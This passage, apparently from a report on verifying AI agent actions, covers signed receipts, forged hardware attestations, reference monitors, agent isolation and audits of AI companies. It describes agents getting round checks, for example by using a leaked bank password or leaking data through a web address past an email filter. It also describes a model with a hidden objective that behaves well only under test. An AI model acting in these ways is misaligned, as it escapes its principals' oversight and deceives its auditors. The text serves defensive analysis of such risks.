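That could be an independent witness of the kind Abak proposes. Farley notes that storing a hash beside the receipts doesn't help, because whoever deletes the receipts can delete the hash too. A firm might also keep two consistent chains, one for the tax office and one for its bank. Each chain would pass every check, and the tax office and the bank would discover the deception only if they compared hashes.

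None of this shows whether receipt 1 was true when the firm signed it. The signature is computed from the text, whether or not the text is true. If the control system recorded "allow" without applying the policy, the receipt is still valid. If the firm publishes the policy and provides the request details, an outsider can check the policy against its hash in the receipt and, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, reapply it to see whether "allow" was the right answer.

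Farley's format can also record the evidence behind a decision, but that evidence can easily look better than it is. Suppose receipt 1 includes "goods received: satisfied" and names the warehouse as the source. The firm wrote that entry, including the warehouse's name. Farley would have readers count it as independent only if the warehouse signed the claim with its own key, the reader got that key from somewhere other than the receipt, and the firm doesn't control the key. Even then, the signed claim isn't tied to the payment, so the warehouse's statement that a delivery arrived could appear, with a valid signature, in the receipts for two different invoices.

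Receipts are the weakest of the three as evidence that a program ran, since they depend on trusting whoever operates it. But they are quick to verify, taking about 97 microseconds in Zhou's version of certificates and linked records. They also provide a history, which a single attestation does not. A sensible combination is to run the control system in a protected environment and keep its signing key there, so that the firm can't sign a receipt the program didn't produce.

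### When hardware or mathematics fails

That combination depends on the environment keeping its keys secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, the researchers could produce valid attestations for programs running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

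Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type, and AMD takes the same position. This is a defensible way to design a chip, but it makes an attestation only as reliable as the physical security of the building that houses the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that anyone relying on an attestation has to judge the site separately. The attestation may not identify the site. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of a company that uses such hardware, explains that an Intel attestation from Google's cloud doesn't show that the machine is in a Google data centre. Intel has published a method for operators to sign for the processors they control, but the tools were not yet available when the post appeared.

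This matters a good deal for the Airlock because Ciliberto and colleagues let anybody host it. If the travel agency hosts it in its own office, the party that the attestation is supposed to keep honest has physical access to the machine. A large cloud company would be a better host, but the family would then be trusting that company. Jin and colleagues say that they trust Amazon. Only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation, so the proof that a guardrail ran amounts to Amazon's statement that it did. That may well be good enough, since Amazon has little reason to lie about a guardrail.

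Forging an attestation doesn't always require physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge attestations on AMD processors using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued updates that fix the flaw. Anyone checking an attestation therefore needs to know whether the machine had the updates, as well as which program it loaded.

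Cryptographic proofs avoid the hardware problem but have their own flaws, often in how the calculation is translated into equations. Many proof systems do arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number *p*, like a clock. If *p* were 10,007, then 11,807 and 1,800 would count as the same number, and a proof about a payment of 1,800 euros would also fit a payment of 11,807. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and intermediate results in a language model can come close to it. Solberg warns that if an equation holds only because of the wrap-around, a provider can change the calculation and still pass. Sable therefore comes with a proof that every quantity stays within bounds. It also has to split up its table lookups, because the standard technique for proving them is unsound for more than *p* lookups, and a run of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion.

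FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean. But the paper, the Lean version and the working code are separate, and Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that all three agree. As with proof-carrying code, somebody has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the one they wanted proved.

All of these methods also depend on signatures, hashes or other cryptography that nobody has proved secure. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed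 up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat". According to CNA, the White House assessed that they pose no immediate and widespread threat.

The companies named no algorithms, so a firm that signs its receipts with Ed25519, the default in Farley's format, can't tell from the statement whether it has a problem.

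### Records that have to last

A payment's signature needs to stay secure for only a few seconds, but a record of the payment may have to convince a court or a tax inspector ten years later. Suppose an inspector in 2036 finds a receipt dated 2026 for the 1,800 euros, and the signature method has since been broken. The signature can no longer show whether the receipt is genuine or was forged in 2035 and backdated. Farley notes that a stolen key likewise throws suspicion on every receipt ever signed with it.

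The inspector then needs evidence of the receipt's date that doesn't depend on its signature. If the firm gave its auditor the hash 4fd8 in 2026, a forger would have to invent different receipts that produce the same hash. This evidence depends on the hash function and on the auditor having kept its copy unaltered. Farley expects the hash function, SHA-256, to hold up against quantum computers, but it could have some other weakness. Giving the hash to several parties removes the dependence on one auditor.

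The firm can also sign its old records again with a newer method, as long as it does so before the old one fails. One new signature on the final hash covers everything before it. Signing each receipt again would break the chain, because the hashes cover the signatures. Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, for new systems. But it would be unwise to treat any method as permanent. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the weaknesses they found had always existed, so a signature made before a weakness was announced isn't necessarily safe.

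Attestations are harder to keep up to date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that if a chip's cryptography is built in, changing the method means replacing the chip. For existing attestations, the firm's best option is probably to have another party check them now and sign the result with a newer method.

A hash is also useless in 2036 if nobody has kept the data it was computed from. To check an old attestation, the inspector needs the program and a way to build exactly the same version from its source code. To check an old receipt, they need the policy and the public key. To check an old proof, they need the checker and the proof itself, which can take up a lot of space. A firm that pays 10,000 invoices a year and keeps one Sable proof of 4,096 tokens for each would add about 1.4 terabytes a year. With FlashProve's proofs of 1,024 tokens, the firm would add under 200 gigabytes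 a year. The receipts would fit on a memory stick.

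## What escapes a check on each action

Suppose the checker is sound, the keys are safe, the right program is running, and every payment the agent submits gets a correct verdict. The firm can still lose money in two ways. The agent may make a payment without submitting it for checking, or it may submit several payments that are each within the rules but do damage together.

### The reference monitor

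In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. They could write their own programs, so the main danger was a legitimate user whose program read or changed other people's files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes the answer that a panel of experts recommended. A *reference monitor* compares every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. It has three requirements:

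- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every attempt goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the last requirement, nobody would know whether the monitor meets the other two. One Honeywell computer failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to use a disk or a printer, and the operating system ran mostly with that protection switched off. One could count the operating system as part of the monitor, but with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Teams testing the computer's security broke in several times.

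An AI agent can easily end up with a similar way around a check. A payment gateway may check every request it receives, but if the agent can also run commands on a server where somebody has left the bank password in a file, it can make payments without going through the gateway. Anderson's rule is that any program exempt from the check counts as part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. Here those programs would include the agent itself, which nobody can analyse completely.

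In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They are also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the gateway approves a supplier at nine o'clock and the firm removes that supplier from the list at noon, a remembered approval would still let a payment through at three.

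Unwanted routes are hard to find because normal work doesn't use them. People soon complain when a gateway wrongly refuses payments, but not when a forgotten password still lets payments bypass it. Test attacks can find some of these routes, but Anderson notes that when testers fail to break in, the system's security remains unknown.

### Keeping the agent inside

The Airlock is a reference monitor for an agent's tool calls. To make its mediation complete, Ciliberto and colleagues add an assumption, A7, called *isolation of the agent*. It has three parts:

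- Apart from the calls that the Airlock runs for it, nothing the agent does changes the world, the recorded state or a tool that is running.
- A running tool gets nothing from the agent except the input, which is fixed when the call starts.
- What happens during a call does not depend on what the agent is computing in the meantime.

"The agent" here includes every process that runs for it. The usual way to isolate it is to run it in a virtual machine with no network connection, except perhaps to its model provider. The bank credentials stay where only the Airlock's tools can use them.

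Suppose the budget is 2,000 euros and the Airlock has recorded 1,828 as committed. The agent then finds a password for the bank's website and pays another 1,800 there. If the Airlock's state lists only payments made through the Airlock, it still shows 1,828, so the constraint holds even though the record no longer matches the real total. If the Airlock instead reads the total from the bank, that total rises above 2,000 during an operation whose model did not allow for the change, so the assumption that the models cover everything was false.

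It is much better for the designers to keep the password away from the agent than to widen the models to include whatever the agent might do on the website. In the wider models, overspending could happen during any call, so no call would have a valid proof. The Airlock would then refuse every payment, while the website would still accept them.

Under A7, the firm can work out what each tool does without running an agent, and the result holds for any agent it later uses, including a hostile one. Isolation is stricter than necessary, because the agent could keep direct access to a service if the models covered everything it could do there. Isolation also restricts only the agent, so a clerk with the same password could still empty the account.

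An agent can also use approved tools to get around a check. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent that can send emails, query a database and open web pages. A filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent reads sensitive data from the database, puts it in the address of a web page, and opens the page in the browser. Whoever runs the site receives the data, and the filter doesn't detect the leak because no email was sent.

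McCann also considers monitoring that covers 99 per cent of the routes. If each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking an unmonitored route, the chance that at least one of *n* actions does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 actions and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but real actions are not independent. An honest purchasing agent may use the same monitored route all year, while an attacker will look for the unmonitored one and needs to find it only once. The share of routes covered is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

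### "Nothing else happened"

Isolation is the negative claim that the agent has no other route. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement", and point out that proving it means showing that the designers have anticipated every possible threat.

Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). During the 1980s, inspectors found that the material matched Iraq's declarations. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA had been inspecting for years. The IAEA then set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives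 inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

Iraq now had to show that nothing was left. By the late 1990s, the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make nuclear weapons, but it could not rule out hidden documents or small components. Iraq also obstructed the UN inspectors who worked alongside the IAEA. Harack and colleagues attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, although its obstruction had been easy to take as a sign of hidden weapons.

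Harack and colleagues expect the same difficulty with international agreements on AI. A state can show that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration would show that it lacks one. It can give a credible account of what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. Inspectors have three ways of coping with this:

- They start from declared sites, activities and people, because there is a limited number of them and the claims about them are concrete.
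- They search separately for omissions, which also deters cheating.
- They account for an input whose total they know, such as computing power.

For example, if a state has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for the work of 95,000, any secret project can use at most 5,000. This limit fails if the state is also making chips in secret, although a secret factory would take money and people away from the known factories.

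The money in the firm's account is an input of this kind. Suppose the account starts the month with 20,000 euros, nothing comes in, the bank charges nothing, and the log shows two payments of 1,800. The balance should be 16,400. If the bank reports 14,600, another 1,800 has left by a route the log didn't cover. This comparison reveals an unlogged payment, which a hash chain can't do. But it works only after the money has gone, and only for accounts the firm knows about. If the agent accepted an offer by email, the firm may owe 1,800 euros without any change in the balance.

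### Three permitted payments

Now suppose that every payment does go through the check. In one month the agent pays three genuine invoices of 1,800 euros each, to three approved suppliers. Each payment is under the 2,000 euro limit, but together they come to 5,400. The manager has always kept such spending under 5,000 a month and assumed that the agent would too, but nobody wrote this down. The check correctly approved each payment, and no single payment was at fault, since any two of the three would have totalled less than 5,000.

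If the firm writes the cap down and gives the check a running total, the check rejects the third payment because it would bring the total to 5,400. But the system must also update the total in time. Suppose it adds a payment only when the bank's receipt arrives, and the agent submits the second and third payments before either receipt arrives. Each check adds 1,800 to the recorded total of 1,800 and gets 3,600, so both payments go through.

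Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this with a ledger that reserves the money before the bank receives the instruction. If the system repeats an instruction, it uses the same identifier, so the bank treats it as the same payment. As long as the bank respects the limit on each instruction, spending can't exceed the reserved total, even if charges arrive after the contract closes.

The ledger also has to cover everybody who can spend. If three agents each spend 1,800 euros and have separate ledgers, each with a cap of 5,000, no ledger shows the total of 5,400. A monthly cap also would not stop an agent from splitting one invoice for 3,600 euros into two payments to get round the limit of 2,000 per payment. To prevent that, the firm needs a rule that adds up all payments for the same invoice. These rules are not hard to write once somebody has thought of them.

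### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor cannot enforce some other rules even when somebody has written them down. A *run* is the whole sequence of events in a system, and it may go on forever. A simple monitor can only watch the run and halt it. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. The reason, according to the lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, is that the monitor has to decide whether to halt based on what has happened so far in the current run.

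A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. "Never spend more than 5,000 euros in a month" is a safety property because the payment that takes the month's total over 5,000 euros breaks the rule, whatever happens next. A safety property in this technical sense need not protect anybody from harm.

A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, such as "every valid invoice eventually gets paid." However a run begins, it can still go on to satisfy the rule. If the firm hasn't paid an invoice after 90 days, it may still pay on day 91, so there is no point at which the rule has definitely been broken. Halting the run would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid.

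A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can see the relevant events and stop them. "Pay within 30 days" is a safety property, since a run that reaches day 31 without a payment has broken it, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. A system that can act as well as halt the run can enforce more properties, for example by paying the invoice itself on day 29.

The Airlock can act in this way. In the travel contract, it starts the refund procedure by the deadline if the agent hasn't finished the job. The family therefore knows that either the settlement or the refund procedure will have started by then, but it can't be sure of getting its trip. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't ensure that a pending request will ever run.

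### Leaks that no single run shows

Rules about secrets are difficult for another reason. Suppose the firm doesn't want its suppliers to know when it is short of cash. Compare two agents that pay invoices due after 30 days:

| | Firm has plenty of cash | Firm is short of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Pays on day 30 | Pays on day 30 |
| Agent B | Pays on day 10 | Pays on day 30 |

Every payment is authorised, within the limit and on time. Agent A pays on day 30 whether or not the firm is short of cash, while agent B pays on day 30 only when it is. A supplier who knows these habits learns nothing from A's payment on day 30, but learns from B's that the firm is short of cash. When the firm is short of cash, both agents produce the same run, so a monitor that sees only this run must give the same verdict for both and will be wrong about one of them. Whether the payment reveals the shortage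 depends on what the agent would have done if the firm had had plenty of cash.

In 2010 Michael Clarkson and Schneider gave a general account of such rules. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a run satisfies it by being in the set. An information-flow rule is a *hyperproperty*, a set of sets of runs. It allows or forbids the whole collection of runs a system can produce. In the example, it allows agent A's pair of runs and forbids agent B's.

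A monitor can still help if the firm accepts a stricter rule. "Never pay before day 30" is a safety property, and an agent that obeys it and pays on time reveals nothing through its payment dates. The firm then loses any discounts for paying early. Necula's rule against sending anything after reading a file is similarly strict, and a version of it would have stopped the leak in McCann's example.

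### What Rice's theorem rules out

McCann thinks that the gaps have a deeper cause than missing rules. In his account, every system has two boundaries. One encloses everything that the system can do, and the other everything that its rules cover. Anything the system can do without a rule is a risk. A rule about something the system can't do is "theater", such as a filter for credit card numbers on an agent that has no access to any. He argues that adding filters and monitors to a finished system can't in general make the two boundaries coincide. His argument relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953:

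1. People write agents in general-purpose programming languages, which can express any computation.
2. Whether a program's effects comply with a policy depends on what the program does, not on how somebody wrote it.
3. Any policy worth having allows some programs and forbids others.
4. Rice's theorem: if a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.
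5. So no procedure can decide for every program whether its effects comply.
6. Filters, training and monitoring all try to decide this.
7. So they must miss some violations, block some harmless behaviour, or both.

The argument is sound up to step 5, as an example shows. For any program that makes no payments, we can write a second program that runs it and then pays 3,000 euros. The second program breaks the 2,000 euro limit only if the first one finishes. A perfect compliance checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

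Step 6 is the weak point. The firm's gateway waits for a request and compares 1,800 with 2,000, without analyzing everything the agent's program might do. The request has only a few fields, however complicated the program behind it may be. McCann writes that no monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy, but a gateway doesn't have to predict the next action because the agent has to submit it first.

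McCann accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to content filters either, because they judge one output at a time. He objects instead that nobody can define "harmful" or "private" precisely enough for ordinary language, so a filter will always make mistakes. This is a good objection, but it has nothing to do with the theorem, since it would apply equally to an agent that always stopped after ten steps.

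Checking a supplied proof is also compatible with Rice's theorem, which rules out a procedure that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A proof checker doesn't attempt this. Like Necula and Lee's kernel, it may reject a safe program that comes without a valid proof.

McCann also grants that the question may be decidable for programs in a restricted language. The packet filters were such programs, because they could only jump forward. He adds that there may still be too many possibilities to check. An agent that takes twenty steps, choosing at each step one of five tools and one of ten inputs for it, can act in 50²⁰ ways, or about 10³⁴.

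The theorem rules out an automatic procedure that inspects any agent's program once, never makes a mistake, and makes later checks unnecessary. The firm spent 5,400 euros for a different reason. Nobody had written down the cap, so the system didn't keep a running total, which would have stopped the third payment without any analysis of the agent.

### Separating computation from effects

McCann's remedy is to build systems in which programs can compute but can't act. To have something done, a program produces a *directive*, a structured description such as "pay 1,800 euros to supplier 42". All directives go to a single boundary, which checks whether the program has the necessary permission and then carries out the action or refuses. A directive is a short piece of data, so a program can always determine whether it has a certain permission.

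He calls the result *coterminous governance* because the boundary then checks everything the system can do. He also requires that the programs be able to express everything the system is meant to do, since otherwise a system that did nothing would qualify. The design is essentially a reference monitor with complete mediation, built into the language people use to write the agent's workflow.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof about such a design, based on the workflow system of McCann's company, Mashin. The system runs four checks before each directive and three steps, such as recording, after it. If a check fails, the program goes into an endless loop and the action never happens. The theorem uses a flag that is initially off and that any governance check switches on. A program counts as safe if it acts on the outside world only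 while the flag is on. McCann proves that every program that can only issue directives is safe in this sense when it runs through the system.

This is weaker than it sounds because, by the paper's definition, any check turns the flag on, whatever the result, and it never turns off. A program that made one check and then ten unchecked payments would also count as safe. The protection comes instead from the system running its checks before every directive. McCann also compared the running software with a formal specification on more than 70,000 random sequences of directives. On the 188th input, the comparison revealed a bug in the permission logic that ordinary tests had missed. After he fixed it, there were no disagreements.

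The proof assumes that programs can only issue directives, which is much like assuming isolation. Somebody still has to make sure this is true on the firm's computers. McCann says most existing agent frameworks let code act directly, so they would need a new architecture and not just an extra layer. Anderson's panel reached the same conclusion about operating systems in 1972.

McCann also concedes that such a system enforces a bad policy as faithfully as a good one. If the policy limits each payment to 2,000 euros but sets no monthly cap, each of the three directives has the necessary permission, and the boundary pays out 5,400 euros and records every payment correctly.

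## External audit

An outside accountant reviewing the month's bank statement might well notice the three payments and ask the manager whether 5,400 euros is normal, which the payment system never checks.

An *audit* is an independent party's reasoned opinion on whether something meets stated criteria. The auditor should have no stake in the result and should be able to explain how the evidence supports the opinion. The criteria for a company's accounts are accounting rules. For an AI purchasing agent, they might be the company's payment policy or the vendor's claims about the agent.

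*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that an auditor means the opinion to give. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of accounts, distinguishes two degrees:

- **Reasonable assurance** is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state outright that, for instance, the firm's payments complied with its policy in all material respects.
- **Limited assurance** takes less work, often mainly questions to staff and comparisons of figures. The auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest that the payments broke the policy.

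An auditor who does less work has fewer chances to find problems, so readers of a limited-assurance report need to know what work the auditor did.

Audits also differ in whether they test a *control* or an *outcome*. To test a control, the auditor might submit a payment of 2,100 euros and see whether the gateway refuses it. To test an outcome, the auditor might phone the supplier and ask whether the 1,800 euros arrived. In the case of the forged invoice, the gateway would pass the control test, but the real supplier would say it had never sent the invoice.

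Telephoning about every payment would take too long, so auditors sample. As with random reruns of a model, a clean sample is weak evidence that rare faults are absent. If 20 of the firm's 10,000 invoices a year are forgeries, a random sample of 60 has an 89 per cent chance of missing them all. A good auditor would therefore look first at payments to accounts whose details had recently changed, rather than rely on random sampling alone.

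### Audits and proofs compared

| | Machine-checked proof | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden | Whoever wants to act must find the proof | The company must open its records, and the auditor must find the evidence |
| What is sampled | Nothing: the proof covers every case in the model | Some of the payments, tests, documents and staff |
| Who judges | A program that always gives the same answer | People, who may disagree |
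| When it happens | Before the action | Usually afterwards, and at intervals |
| What happens on error | A faulty proof stops the action, but a faulty specification lets the same mistake through every time | A missed fault may last until the next audit, and the auditor may face a lawsuit or lose a licence |

Proof and audit can support each other. The agent's proof covers each payment but rests on assumptions, some of which an auditor can check. For example, the auditor can compare the proof's assumed cap on bank charges with the bank's current terms and with the charges on past statements.

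### Levels of assurance for AI companies

An auditor can also examine the company that develops a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for *frontier* systems, defined there as those no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its policies, the law and good industry practice. They would consider misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also look at the whole company, because a model that is unavailable to customers may still do harm inside the company.

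How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much the company shows and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
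| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company, seen more as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Risks across the full range of systems and processes, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to expose deception by the company | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

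Depending on their level of access, auditors may examine a model's internals, its training process, the company's use of computing power and records of the company's decisions, and may interview staff. Some of this information is too sensitive to leave the company's premises, so part of the audit team might read it there under a strict confidentiality agreement.

At the lower assurance levels, a competent auditor could give a dishonest company a favourable report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acknowledged after a 2025 review that its practices would not have been robust to a developer who tried to game them. AAL-4 would prevent such deception, but a company can be honest with its auditor and still take a large risk.

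Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Some commercial audits now include regular retesting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that combines an examination of a supplier's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. A supplier that changed its model monthly would still run two untested versions between tests.

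Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. They also know from experience how little outsiders usually see.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The Accord is a single page, and Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

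Each company promised four layers of oversight, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same question.
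4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December, the White House and the companies set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will aim to have the board committee meet. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

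The words "as intended" limit what the auditor has to find out. The company decides what it intends its controls to do, and the Accord sets no standard for what counts as safe. If a firm deliberately set its payment limit at 200,000 euros, a gateway that enforced this limit would be operating as intended. The first layer names some results to avoid, such as hacking, but does not specify how much risk is too much. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and these may fill the gap.

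The Accord also leaves open who may do the audit. *US AI accord*, by Kumari, points out that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Desai adds that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so one company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, another could hire a strict auditor with no ties to it, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the Accord's text does leave these points out.

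### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster growth in AI capabilities leaves less time to find and fix their dangers. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

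METR saw much more than an outsider normally would. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the evidence, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, records of code changes, and about 15 interviews. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few other items. Two Anthropic researchers also spent much time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback, so METR's conclusions depended partly on the company's own measurements.

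Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. They saw no significant bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but they were not confident, because they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

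According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

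Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a real reason for secrecy, especially if the acceleration is itself dangerous. A second evaluator could read the same evidence and report whether it agreed, which would give the public two judgements without releasing the details.

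Companies have redacted less from other METR reports. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

In October, Anthropic began a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and much the same access as its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR meets that condition and takes no fees, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

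The acceleration study had no pass mark, so it was not strictly an audit. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came closer, because it compared the August report with Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. The review agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

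### What good behaviour in tests can show

Evaluators more often have to judge a model by its behavior in tests. In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests, however well designed, cannot support some of the claims that laws now call for. They accept that tests can show that a model has a capability, or put bounds on its bias, but they object to claims of absence, above all the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

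Suppose the purchasing agent's supplier has secretly trained it to favour the supplier's own products, but only when nobody is testing it. In tests, it produces the same record as an honest agent, so an auditor cannot use the record to tell the two agents apart.

How much passed tests should reduce the firm's suspicion depends on how reliably a biased agent can tell tests from real use. Suppose the firm starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the agent is biased, and an unbiased agent would pass every test. If a biased agent would pass each test only half the time, independently of the others, ten passes reduce the suspicion to about 1 in 9,000. If a biased agent always recognises a test and behaves well in it, ten thousand passes leave the suspicion at 10 per cent. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models did distinguish tests from real use, though that doesn't mean they always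 can.

Seth and Sankarapu define the *audit gap* as the difference between the access evaluators need to produce the evidence a law requires and the access they can get. They ranked access on a five-step scale, from observing a model's behaviour to working with its internals with a government's backing, and applied the scale to 21 laws and other instruments. They found a gap in all seven of the instruments they discuss most closely. They judged it worst for SB-53, California's law on frontier AI, which they think assumes evidence from inside the model. The ratings involve judgement and leave out special one-off access. METR's new arrangement at Anthropic might narrow the gap at that company.

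Their remedy has two main parts. Laws should limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry, and companies should extend their voluntary agreements with evaluators to cover evidence from inside the model. They name three kinds:

- A *linear probe* is a simple formula that takes the numbers inside a running model and estimates, for example, whether it is being deceptive.
- *Activation patching* copies some of those numbers from one run into another, to find out which of them cause a behaviour.
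- *Before-and-after comparisons* look for what a round of training changed.

Some evidence suggests this could work. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams with such tools were much better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. In another study, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

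But that error rate matters a lot if deception is rare. If 100 out of a million replies were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A person would have to review the flagged replies carefully to find the deceptive ones.

A more serious objection is that the argument against behavioural tests also applies to probes of a model's internals. Researchers build a probe from known examples of deception, and a model might deceive in a way those examples don't cover. A clean reading would then be as uninformative as a clean behavioural test. Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this by calling evidence from inside the model necessary but not yet sufficient. Their proposal is still worth trying, because a model that has learned to pass one kind of test may fail the other.

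The firm may also not need to know whether its agent has a hidden objective. It can limit each payment, require competing quotes, and compare the agent's choices with market prices. These measures work against a biased agent whatever its motives, as long as it can't get around them. They are less reassuring where a single action could do enormous harm, which is the kind of case Seth and Sankarapu have in mind.

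### Undetectable backdoors

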